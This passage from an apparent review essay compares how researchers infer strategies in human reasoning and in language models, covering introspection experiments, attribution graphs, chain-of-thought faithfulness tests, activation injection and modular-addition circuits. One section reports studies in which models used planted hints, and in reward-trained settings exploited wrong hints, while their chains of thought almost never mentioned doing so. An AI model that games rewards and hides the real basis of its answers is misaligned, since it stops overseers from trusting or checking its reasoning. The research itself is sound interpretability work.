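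Both sides also discuss an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They then typically tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning.

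According to Ericsson and Simon, the people who didn't remember the hint were those who said the solution came in a single step, while everyone who described several steps mentioned the hint. This fits their view that people can't report a thought that passed too quickly to remember.

It doesn't explain another of Maier's results. Some people first saw him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of them said that this hint had helped and that the swinging cord had played no part. They had left out a cause and also named a wrong one, as Nisbett and Wilson would predict.

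### When the instructions change the strategy

Instructions can also influence what people report. In *Telling Stories*, Kirk and Ashcraft (2001) had adults solve simple arithmetic problems and report their strategies. Some instructions encouraged people to say they had remembered the answer, and others to say they had worked it out. The reports shifted toward the strategy the instructions encouraged, and response times changed too.

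If people had only changed their descriptions, their times should have stayed the same. The instructions therefore seem to have changed at least some of the strategies themselves. Someone who hears that adults often work out sums may start working out 6 + 7 instead of remembering the answer. Their report would then be accurate, but the investigator would learn little from it about how they normally add.

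### How well people know their own weights and strategies

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested people's reports of how they made the kind of choice that the adaptive toolbox is meant to explain. About 300 people in each of three studies made 100 choices between homes or films that differed on nine attributes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and which shortcuts, if any, they had used. The researchers also estimated these weights and shortcuts from the choices.

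To test whether people were just inferring their weights from their own behaviour, the researchers showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The table gives the average correlation between reported and estimated weights in the studies that had observers.

| | Homes | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Person who made the choices | .80 | .57 |
| Observer who saw the choices | .63 | .32 |

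People knew more about their weights than observers could work out, and more than experts expected. On average, 147 decision scientists predicted a correlation of .44 for the home studies. About half of the people in those studies used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but when the researchers excluded them from the first home study, the correlation was still .75.

People were less accurate about their strategies. Between 35% and 47% reported the right combination of shortcuts, compared with 17% expected by chance. This may underestimate what they knew, because "right" here means the combination that best fitted their choices. If the fitting procedure identified the combination actually used for 70% of people, even perfect reports would be counted as right only 70% of the time.

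The results fit Ericsson and Simon's view fairly well. A person who chose mainly by size was probably paying attention to size, and so could report it. The researchers had also told participants at the start to notice how they were choosing, which shoppers don't normally do.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

A language model asked how it solved a problem can give a clear but wrong answer. In the best-known example, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025).

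They found two paths running in parallel. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The only number ending in 5 within five of 92 is 95, so the two results together give the answer. Neither path could have produced the answer alone, so they are better seen as two parts of one strategy than as a blend of two strategies.

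When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The trace showed no such carrying. The researchers think the model developed its paths for adding by being trained to predict correct answers, but learned how to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying.

The model's mistakes might not have revealed the difference either. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85, but so would a model whose rough estimate came out at 84, because the last digit would still be a 5. An answer of 105 would be more informative, since it could come from an estimate that was too high but not from forgetting to carry.

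### How the paths were traced

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the method with another example from the same research, in which the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The tracing has three steps.

1. Train a substitute for parts of the network. It has to produce the same results as the original, but it consists of units that people can interpret, such as one that responds to Texas.
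2. For a single prompt, calculate how much each active unit contributed to the others and to the answer. The resulting diagram, an attribution graph, proposes a path from the question to the answer.
3. Change a unit on that path and see whether the original model's answer changes as expected. When the researchers suppressed the Texas unit and activated one for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

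The last step makes this much stronger evidence than a diagram alone. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the units still belong to the substitute. A substitute could match the original's results in every test and still reach them in a different way. The intervention makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The tracing also leaves parts of the calculation unexplained. The substitute doesn't reproduce the original perfectly, and the graph includes the difference as an error with no interpretation. The method doesn't explain the model's attention pattern, which determines what information moves from one part of the text to another, so the graph can show what the model did with the digits but not why it attended to them. Each graph takes a lot of human work and covers only one prompt, so the trace of 36 + 59 doesn't show that the model adds every pair of numbers this way.

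Even so, the mismatch is hard to dismiss. The model's account could be correct only if the substitute missed a carrying procedure in the original and showed two other paths instead.

### Hints that models don't mention

In the addition case, researchers had to trace a single answer in detail. They can test many more answers by planting a hint, much as Maier did, and checking whether the chain of thought mentions that the model used it.

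An early test of language models closely resembles the stockings experiment. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. One was a remark that a professor thought the answer was A, and another was hidden data attached to the question that gave the answer. The researchers asked each question with and without the hint, and examined the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported using the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

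Some of the switches would have happened without the hint. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions twice without a hint and switches to each of the other three options 4 times. With a hint, it switches to the hinted option 40 times, and 10 of those chains of thought mention using the hint. The hint probably caused only about 36 of the 40 switches, so the share that mention it is about 28% (10 of 36) rather than 25% (10 of 40). Chen and colleagues make a similar correction.

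They also trained models in settings that rewarded choosing a hinted wrong answer. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of the problems, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. An investigator reading their chains of thought would have found arguments for the chosen answers and missed the strategy that produced them.

The models could easily use these hints without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a hint was too complex for the models to use without working through it in writing, their chains of thought almost always showed that they had used it. The low rates in the earlier study therefore apply to influences that need little reasoning and shouldn't be generalised to every step of a long calculation. They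 also can't be assumed to hold for current models, because they describe models from early 2025 and differed greatly even between two models of that period.

### Why an unmentioned hint tells us more

If a hint changes a model's answer and the chain of thought never mentions the hint, the chain of thought omits part of what produced the answer. A single switch to the hinted option may be random, but a large excess of such switches can't be. Researchers can conclude this without understanding anything else about how the model works.

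A mentioned hint is much weaker evidence that the text is faithful, because the hint is in the prompt and the model can mention it whether or not it made a difference. The people who credited Maier's useless hint were likewise mentioning a hint that hadn't helped them. Nisbett and Wilson found the same problem when they had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later asked them to name a detergent. For eight such cues, memorising the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected word (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. For some of the words, the number of students who said the pairs had influenced them was more than twice the number the pairs could have influenced.

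An omission is limited evidence too. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's view that a report is relatively reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits. A model that leaves out the professor's remark may still have done the algebra it wrote down. But if the algebra leads to A only when a professor has recommended A, the algebra can't fully explain the answer.

### Reported and actual weights in models

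In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) gave models the same kind of test that Morris and colleagues gave people. They trained models to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters. One, Gregor Samsa, might choose between washing machines that differ in price, noise and three other attributes. The researchers randomly set how much weight he gave each attribute and never stated these weights, so a model could learn them only from examples of his choices. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to report the weights as numbers.

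Because the weights are random, a model can't report them accurately by using common sense to guess, for example, how much Gregor Samsa cares about noise. Before this training, all but the smallest of the models already described their choices better than chance, probably because common sense guided both the choices and the descriptions. Nisbett and Wilson thought people's correct reports came about in the same way.

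The table shows one model, a version of Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, at two points in training. Both figures are correlations.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in its choices and the intended weights | .82 | .92 |
| Weights in its choices and the weights it reported | .25 | .83 |

Nobody trained the model to describe its choices, and it learned to make the right ones long before it could describe them. Smaller models in the same family also learned to choose well, but when the researchers trained all of their layers, none learned to describe the new weights accurately.

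The researchers then looked for a cause inside the networks. They suspected that a model can report its weights only if it stores them in a layer early enough for its existing language abilities to use them. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a smaller model, its reports became much more accurate. They also measured which parts of a network mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The overlap was greater in models that reported accurately (.34 compared with .08).

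This is good evidence that some accurate reports depend on the same stored information as the choices. But every character chose by a weighted sum, so the models had to report only the weights, not the procedure. People in the study by Morris and colleagues were better at reporting weights than strategies. A model that correctly reports that price matters most to Gregor Samsa might still be unable to report whether it stopped after comparing prices or added up all five attributes.

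### Planting a thought

Researchers can also test self-reports by changing the model's activations directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations for text in capital letters and subtracted its activations for a similar text without them. The difference served as a pattern for "all caps". He then added such patterns to a model's activations during a different conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

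When researchers injected a concept's activation pattern at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the pattern and named the concept about 20% of the time. In the main example, the model reported something unusual before it had written anything that could have revealed the pattern, so it can't have inferred this from its own text.

Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes through processes inside the network, rather than through text the model has already written. He also requires the model to represent that it is in that state. For example, a model that a researcher has stimulated to say "love" might answer "love" when asked what it is thinking about, without having recognised anything about itself. Lindsey acknowledges that he has only indirect evidence that models meet this last requirement.

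### The critiques of 2026

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that the evidence for introspection in models is insufficient. They first re-examined experiments in which researchers had grouped sentences by the activations they produced in a model. The model then had to learn the grouping from examples, and its success seemed to show that it could read its own activations. But simple classifiers that saw only the words did about as well as the model or better, unlike the observers who served as the comparison in the study by Morris and colleagues.

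Planting a concept in a model's activations avoids this problem, because the text contains no clue to it. Singh and colleagues object that the model may only detect that something is unusual. To test this, they added trials in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept without any change to its activations. Four models with public weights often reported an injection on these trials, even after being told to distinguish injections from the prompt's influence. Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on the Claude models Lindsey studied, because outside researchers can't access those models' activations.

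They also consider a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The message would be accurate and would depend on the right internal state, but few people would say that the program was reflecting on itself.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a task designed to meet some of these objections. The researchers planted a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". They scored only the first thing it would write. Three models named the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. When the researchers planted random patterns of the same size instead, accuracy was below chance, so the models weren't just detecting large activations.

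Inside the networks, the researchers found two small groups of attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. One group influenced whether a model reported a change. The other, made up of one or two heads, influenced which position the model named. When the researchers made those one or two heads attend to a different position, the models most often named that position instead.

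Zou and colleagues count noticing an anomaly as introspection, not an alternative to it, if the report depends on an internal change and isn't just a direct translation of that change. Part of the disagreement is about what "introspection" should mean. The ability is also unreliable. The researchers kept only the concepts that the models had located best in earlier trials, and with one set of labels a Llama model reported a position in 87% of the trials where nothing had been planted.

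Settling that definition would help only a little in identifying which strategy a model used. A model that can identify which of ten words someone tampered with may still be unable to report whether it used algebra or recalled an answer.

### Having another network describe the activations

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, introduced in 2026, describe a model's activations in English without asking the model for an account of itself. One network writes the description, and another rebuilds the activations from it. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals.

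Šekrst and Geld argue that this reward measures only whether a description contains enough information to identify the activations, not whether it is true. Suppose the first network writes "carrying the 1" whenever the last digits of two numbers add up to ten or more. The second network could use that phrase to rebuild the activations well, even if the model never carries anything. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for general themes and confirming findings by other methods.

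### Steps that do the work

A model that answers 95 and then explains how it got there is in much the same position as the stocking shoppers. A chain of thought looks more like thinking aloud, because it comes before the answer. But at Ericsson and Simon's first two levels, thinking aloud is supposed to accompany a process that would have run without the words, whereas a model's words become part of the input for its next step.

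If Claude 3.5 Haiku had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, it could have used the written 1 when adding the tens. The explanation that was false when given after the answer might then have been accurate. But writing the steps first doesn't guarantee that the model uses them, because it may already have computed the answer. Zhai and colleagues found that they could cut most of the steps from many correct chains of thought without changing the answer. In tests by Srivastava and colleagues, however, a tight limit on length greatly reduced accuracy. Whether a model uses its written steps to reach the answer therefore depends on the model and the problem.

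Memory also differs between people and models. Ericsson and Simon advise asking people immediately, because thoughts fade. A model's earlier activations remain available to its later processing within one conversation, but not in a new one. Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before that word, the model called it intentional. The model's report seems to have drawn on its earlier activations, and Lindsey could make the report wrong by changing them.

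Researchers can also run the same model on the same question as often as they like, with and without a hint, but a person can choose between the stockings for the first time only once. This makes it easier to detect when a model leaves something out than when a person does.

Even when a model uses its chain of thought to reach an answer, the text describes the procedure only down to the level of the written steps. If the model writes "6 + 9 = 15", the text doesn't show how it got 15. People similarly can't report how they carry out a step that has become automatic. Nisbett and Wilson mention the psychologist George Miller's example of asking people for their mother's maiden name. The name comes to mind at once, but people can't say how they found it.

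## Testing the method on known strategies and by intervention

An investigator can check a method for inferring strategies by trying it on data from a known strategy. In a recovery test, the investigator simulates people who use each candidate strategy, fits all the candidates to each simulated person's data, and counts how often the method picks the true one.

### Reading a recovery table

Suppose the candidate strategies are take-the-best, weighted adding and guessing, and each simulated person answers ten problems on which take-the-best and weighted adding give different answers. With an application error of 20%, take-the-best fits best if the person gives its answer at least seven times, guessing fits best if they give it four to six times, and weighted adding fits best if they give it at most three times.

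| True strategy | Take-the-best wins | Weighted adding wins | Guessing wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 88% | under 1% | 12% |
| Weighted adding | under 1% | 88% | 12% |
| Guessing | 17% | 17% | 66% |

Each row shows how the method classifies people who use one strategy. The columns show how far to trust a label, but that also depends on how common the strategies are. If all three are equally common, 84% of the people the method labels as take-the-best users actually use it. If 80% of people guess and 10% use each of the other strategies, this falls to 39%.

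With 40 problems instead of ten, the method identifies 98% of take-the-best users and 96% of guessers. With ten problems and an error rate of 40%, those figures fall to 63% and 25%, even if the investigator knows the error rate. The simulated people therefore need to make errors about as often as real people do.

### A recovery test with five models

Charpentier, Wu and colleagues ran such a test in *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning* (2024), using a task that people could learn in two ways. Participants had to work out which of two tokens was more likely to pay. On each of 160 trials, they first watched another player, who knew the better token, pick a box to get a token. Then they chose a token themselves and saw what it paid. They could learn from their own payoffs (experiential learning) or from which token the other player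 seemed to want (observational learning).

The researchers compared five models. Two each used a single kind of learning, and a third combined both kinds with a fixed weight. The fourth, dynamic arbitration, shifted the weight towards whichever kind had been predicting better. The fifth was a baseline for people who learned nothing, such as those who always preferred one side. In the recovery test, the researchers identified the true model every time.

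The table shows the share of participants each model fitted best.

| | Study 1 (126 people) | Study 2 (493 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20% | 17% |
| Experiential learning | 17% | 5% |
| Observational learning | 32% | 19% |
| Fixed weight | 11% | 32% |
| Dynamic arbitration | 21% | 27% |

A single winning model would have misdescribed most of these people. But the perfect recovery score was an exceedance probability, which measures how certain it is that a model is the most common one in a group, not the error rate for individuals. At the error rate in my invented table, a group of only take-the-best users would almost certainly be classified correctly as a group, even though 12% of its members would get the wrong label. In the real data, the fixed-weight and dynamic models also predicted new choices almost equally well (60.7% and 60.8% in the second study).

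Charpentier and colleagues also simulated each group with the model that fitted it. The simulated learning curves closely matched the real ones, but not when the researchers assigned people to groups at random. Comparing simulated and real curves can reveal a poor model even if it outperforms all the alternatives.

A recovery test can't reveal that a strategy is missing from the list, because every simulated person uses a listed one. Even a method with perfect recovery would have mislabelled Moshagen and Hilbig's simulated people, who picked the first option to reach three yeses. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that the baseline group's behaviour is hard to interpret because the baseline model covers several habits and poor learning can have many causes.

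### Splitting a language model's responses by strategy

With language models, researchers can teach a strategy to a real network instead of only simulating it. In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) trained models on problems with several known solution methods, then tried to recover those methods from the models' responses. They used the correct labels only to score the result.

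Their approach splits the model into two parts. A router reads the problem *x* and draws a strategy variable *z*. A generator then writes the response *y* from *x* and *z*. Together they should produce each response as often as the original model does:

p(y | x) = Σ_z r(z | x) × g(y | x, z)

(In the main experiments *z* is a list of 64 numbers, so the sum is really an integral.)

Matching the responses isn't enough. Suppose a model adds 3, 7, 2 and 8 from left to right half the time and in pairs the other half.

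| | Useful split | Useless split |
|---|---|---|
| Responses when z = 1 | All left to right | Half of each |
| Responses when z = 2 | All in pairs | Half of each |
| Responses overall | Half of each | Half of each |

Both splits reproduce the original responses perfectly, so an objective that rewards only matching those responses can't favour the useful split. The generator also starts as a copy of the original model, which needs no *z*, so training begins close to the useless split. When Altabaa and Lafferty used the standard objective for models of this kind, the responses stayed valid but *z* had little to do with the strategy.

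Their own objective has two terms:

loss = R + β × KL

*R* measures how badly the generator predicts a response given *z*. During training, another network infers *z* from the finished response. The KL term measures how far this inference departs from what the router predicts from the problem alone, so it penalizes putting information into *z*.

They changed *R* in two ways. First, they divided it by the original model's average loss. Suppose a response has 30 tokens, one of which is an even choice between two methods while the rest follow automatically. The original model's loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on that token and zero on the others, an average of 0.023 per token. Knowing the strategy removes all of this loss. But if β is 0.1, putting the strategy into *z* adds a penalty of 0.069, which is larger than the 0.023 reduction in average loss. After the division, the reduction is 1, so using *z*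 is clearly worthwhile.

Second, they gave more weight to tokens with high surprisal, which is −log of the probability that the original model gave the token. In "3+7=10; 10+2=12", the second 10 has fairly high surprisal, because someone adding in pairs would have written 2 there. The 12 does not, because it follows from 10+2. The extra weight therefore falls mostly on tokens where the strategies differ. When the researchers instead gave more weight to the tokens with the lowest surprisal, *z* matched the strategies less well.

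They used six families of problems, with three strategies each.

| Family | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Adding four numbers | Left to right; right to left; in pairs |
| Sorting five numbers | Bubble sort; insertion sort; merge sort |
| Finding a path on a grid | Right first; down first; alternating |
| Solving ax + b = c | Subtract then divide; divide then subtract; inverse operations |
| Converting to another base | Repeated division; by way of binary; splitting into powers |
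| Adding three-digit numbers | Carrying from the right; partial sums from the left; rounding |

To test whether *z* had a stable meaning, Altabaa and Lafferty drew a value for one problem, reused it on another from the same family, and checked whether both solutions followed the same strategy. The three strategies were equally common, so if *z* carried no information about strategy, the solutions would match about a third of the time. With the new objective, versions of the Qwen2.5 model kept the same strategy across problems and still wrote valid solutions. But the meaning of *z* depended on the family, so the same value could stand for one method in sorting and an unrelated one in addition.

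The method succeeded, but in a favourable setting. The problem and the strategy together determined the whole text of each training example, so there was almost nothing else for *z* to capture. Altabaa and Lafferty show theoretically that *z* can capture a superficial feature instead of the strategy if the feature carries more information and is as easy to represent. For example, four equally common layouts carry 2 bits, while three equally common strategies carry only about 1.6.

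The examples also paired strategies with problems at random, so the experiment doesn't test whether a router can learn which problems lead a model to use which strategy. Every strategy was visible in the written steps. The method has yet to be tested on open-ended reasoning, or on strategies that a model acquired without being taught them this way.

### Why a readable strategy may not be in use

Before making any split, Altabaa and Lafferty trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the strategy from the original models' activations. The probes often succeeded, especially at points where the text showed the strategy. So the activations contained information about the strategy, but the network may not have used it.

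Some of the information may come only from the text. Once a model has written "10+2", its later activations will probably reflect those numbers, whatever it does next. A model might also recognise the bat-and-ball puzzle and still solve it with algebra, even though a probe can read the famous answer of 5 cents from its activations. To find out whether the model uses that information, a researcher has to change it in the activations and see whether the answer changes.

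### Changing something and watching the result

An investigator can intervene in four main ways.

| Intervention | Possible with people? | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct a strategy | Yes | It may replace the usual strategy, or change only how someone describes it |
| Change the problem | Yes | The new problem may be harder or prompt a different strategy |
| Alter activations | Only crudely, for example by brain stimulation | The change may create a state that never normally occurs, or other parts may compensate |
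| Retrain | Partly, through practice | The result is a different network, or a person with new habits |

Researchers can collect responses with a supposedly known strategy by telling people or models which one to use, as Couto and colleagues did with lottery choices, but they have to check that the instructions were followed. Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, asked models to solve puzzles about liars and truth-tellers in four ways, and read 100 responses to each instruction. The model Phi-4 made a supposition and traced its consequences in 99% of responses when told to, but it also did so in 88% without any instruction. Telling it to build a chain of deductions raised the use of that strategy from 12% to only 61%. These figures describe the written text, which may not show how the model reached its answer.

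Phi-4 solved between 45% and 49% of the puzzles under each of the four instructions, and 83% under at least one of them. Zhang and colleagues take the 83% as a sign that choosing the best strategy for each puzzle would help greatly. But four independent attempts with these success rates would include a right answer about 92% of the time, so repetition alone could explain the result. Testing this would require a comparison with four attempts under the same instruction.

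Changing the problem can be more revealing, especially if the change makes the old answer wrong. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) describes a test of whether GPT-4 could track people's false beliefs. The model's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was *on* a box instead of *in* it. A score of zero suggests a systematic error rather than guessing, perhaps because the model kept giving the answer that fitted the original story. A smaller drop would be harder to interpret, because the new version might just be more difficult.

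Lin requires researchers who claim that a model works by a human-like mechanism to intervene on the mechanism itself, for example by removing part of the network or replacing its activations. Harrasse and colleagues instead swapped states in a statistical description of the activations, which leaves the network unchanged. Interventions on the network also need controls. If removing a supposed "algebra" component ruins the answer, the researcher should check that removing an unrelated component of the same size doesn't.

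### One algorithm or two for the same sum

Small networks that learn modular addition show what interventions can reveal and how hard it can be to say whether two strategies differ. In modular addition, the count starts again after a certain number, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to do this with 59 numbers. The networks they examined most closely arranged the numbers around circles, and the paper describes two ways to add numbers arranged like this.

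The "clock" algorithm adds the angles of two numbers placed around a circle. The "pizza" algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers and uses its direction from the centre. On a 12-hour dial, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 6 + 10 all give 4. The first two midpoints lie towards 2 and the third towards 8, so all three are on the line through 2 and 8, which represents the answer 4. The pizza algorithm fails for opposite numbers such as 5 and 11, because their midpoint is the centre, where the lines for all the answers cross.

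For inputs *a* and *b*, each algorithm gives every possible answer *c* a score:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here *w* sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. The extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks towards zero as the inputs approach opposite positions, so the scores depend on how far apart the inputs are.

In a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, and the clock formula explained 75%. A recovery calculation shows that the two formulas are so similar that the clock formula would explain 8/π², or about 81%, of the variance even if the pizza formula had produced the scores exactly. The 75% is therefore not partial support for the clock.

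Zhong and colleagues then removed all but one circle. The fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 33%, and to zero when the inputs were certain distances apart, as expected if it used the pizza algorithm. In a network with ordinary attention, accuracy didn't depend on the distance. The researchers also trained new networks with attention of varying strength. Those with weak attention mostly seemed to use the pizza algorithm, and those with strong attention mostly the clock algorithm.

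One result illustrates the difference between finding information in a network and showing that the network uses it. The pizza network had six visible circles, but three of them were enough for 99.7% accuracy, while the other three gave only 16.7% on their own. An investigator who only looked for circles would have treated both sets as equally important. The list of two algorithms was also incomplete, since only 34% of all the one-layer networks trained in the study had circular representations.

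Later work challenged the distinction between the clock and pizza algorithms. For *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded one of the original pizza networks and one of the clock networks, and analysed neurons in groups rather than one at a time. Both networks had the flat disc expected of the pizza algorithm. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave nearly the same result for both designs. They conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't occur naturally in practice.

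McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already argued that both are versions of one more general algorithm. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the answer is where the sets overlap. This is like finding a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

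These findings make it hard to argue that the networks learned two unrelated algorithms, but the measured difference in their outputs still needs an explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, where low values mean that the score for the correct answer depends strongly on the distance between the inputs, the pizza network's value was .17 and the clock network's was .85. The networks could count as using two strategies or two versions of one, depending on how much detail the definition of a strategy includes, so an investigator should settle the definition before counting strategies.

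Networks that use different numbers of neurons may still be using the same strategy. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) changed how networks learned modular addition by evening out the learning signals that the neurons received. The effective number of neurons in use rose from 154 to 254 out of 256, but in their checks they found the same algorithm in both cases.

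Large language models may add differently from networks trained only on this task. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August.

### A worked checklist: "this model reasoned here and recalled there"

Suppose someone says that a model recalled the answer to the original bat-and-ball puzzle but reasoned when it solved an altered version, in which the bat and ball cost $1.30 together and the bat costs 50 cents more than the ball. The results below are invented.

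1. Name the procedures. The earlier candidates for "reasoning" are algebra and a memorised general rule (both give 40 cents on the altered puzzle), and those for "recall" are the famous answer (5 cents) and the famous solution (15 cents).

2. Check which half of the claim the answers can test. On the original puzzle, all four procedures give 5 cents. The right answer there is no evidence of recall, so that half of the claim needs other evidence.

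3. Try the method on known cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a stored table and a general rule can fit the training examples equally well, but only the rule extends to new ones. The researcher could train one copy of the model to memorise answers to invented puzzles and another to solve them by a rule. If the method can't tell the copies apart, it isn't ready for the real model.

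4. Repeat each puzzle many times in several wordings. Lin cites a study in which models' moral judgments changed when the label "Case 1" became "(A)". Suppose 100 runs on the altered puzzle give 40 cents 70 times, 5 cents 20 times and 15 cents 10 times. Then the model may have reasoned in up to about 70 runs, but "it reasoned here" is too broad.

5. Change the structure, for instance by making the bat cost four times as much as the ball, so that a memorised rule about differences no longer works.

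6. Change a written step. In a solution to the original puzzle, the researcher could replace "twice the ball is 10 cents" with "twice the ball is 20 cents" and let the model continue. If it uses the written step, it should answer 10 cents. If it answers 5 cents, it may be recalling the answer, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it.

7. Change the activations. While the model works on the original puzzle, the researcher could replace its activations for the total of $1.10 with those for $1.30. Algebra should now give 15 cents, and recall should still give 5. The researcher should first confirm that the replacement works, for example by asking the model to state the total. An answer of 15 cents wouldn't prove that the model normally uses algebra on this puzzle, because the new total might have stopped it from recognising the famous one.

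8. Claim only what the tests support, and give the model version, the date and the prompts. If the answer stayed at 5 cents in steps 6 and 7, the researcher could write: "On the altered puzzle, the model gave the answer that algebra prescribes in 70 of 100 runs. On the original, its answer didn't depend on the written step or the total that we changed, which suggests recall."
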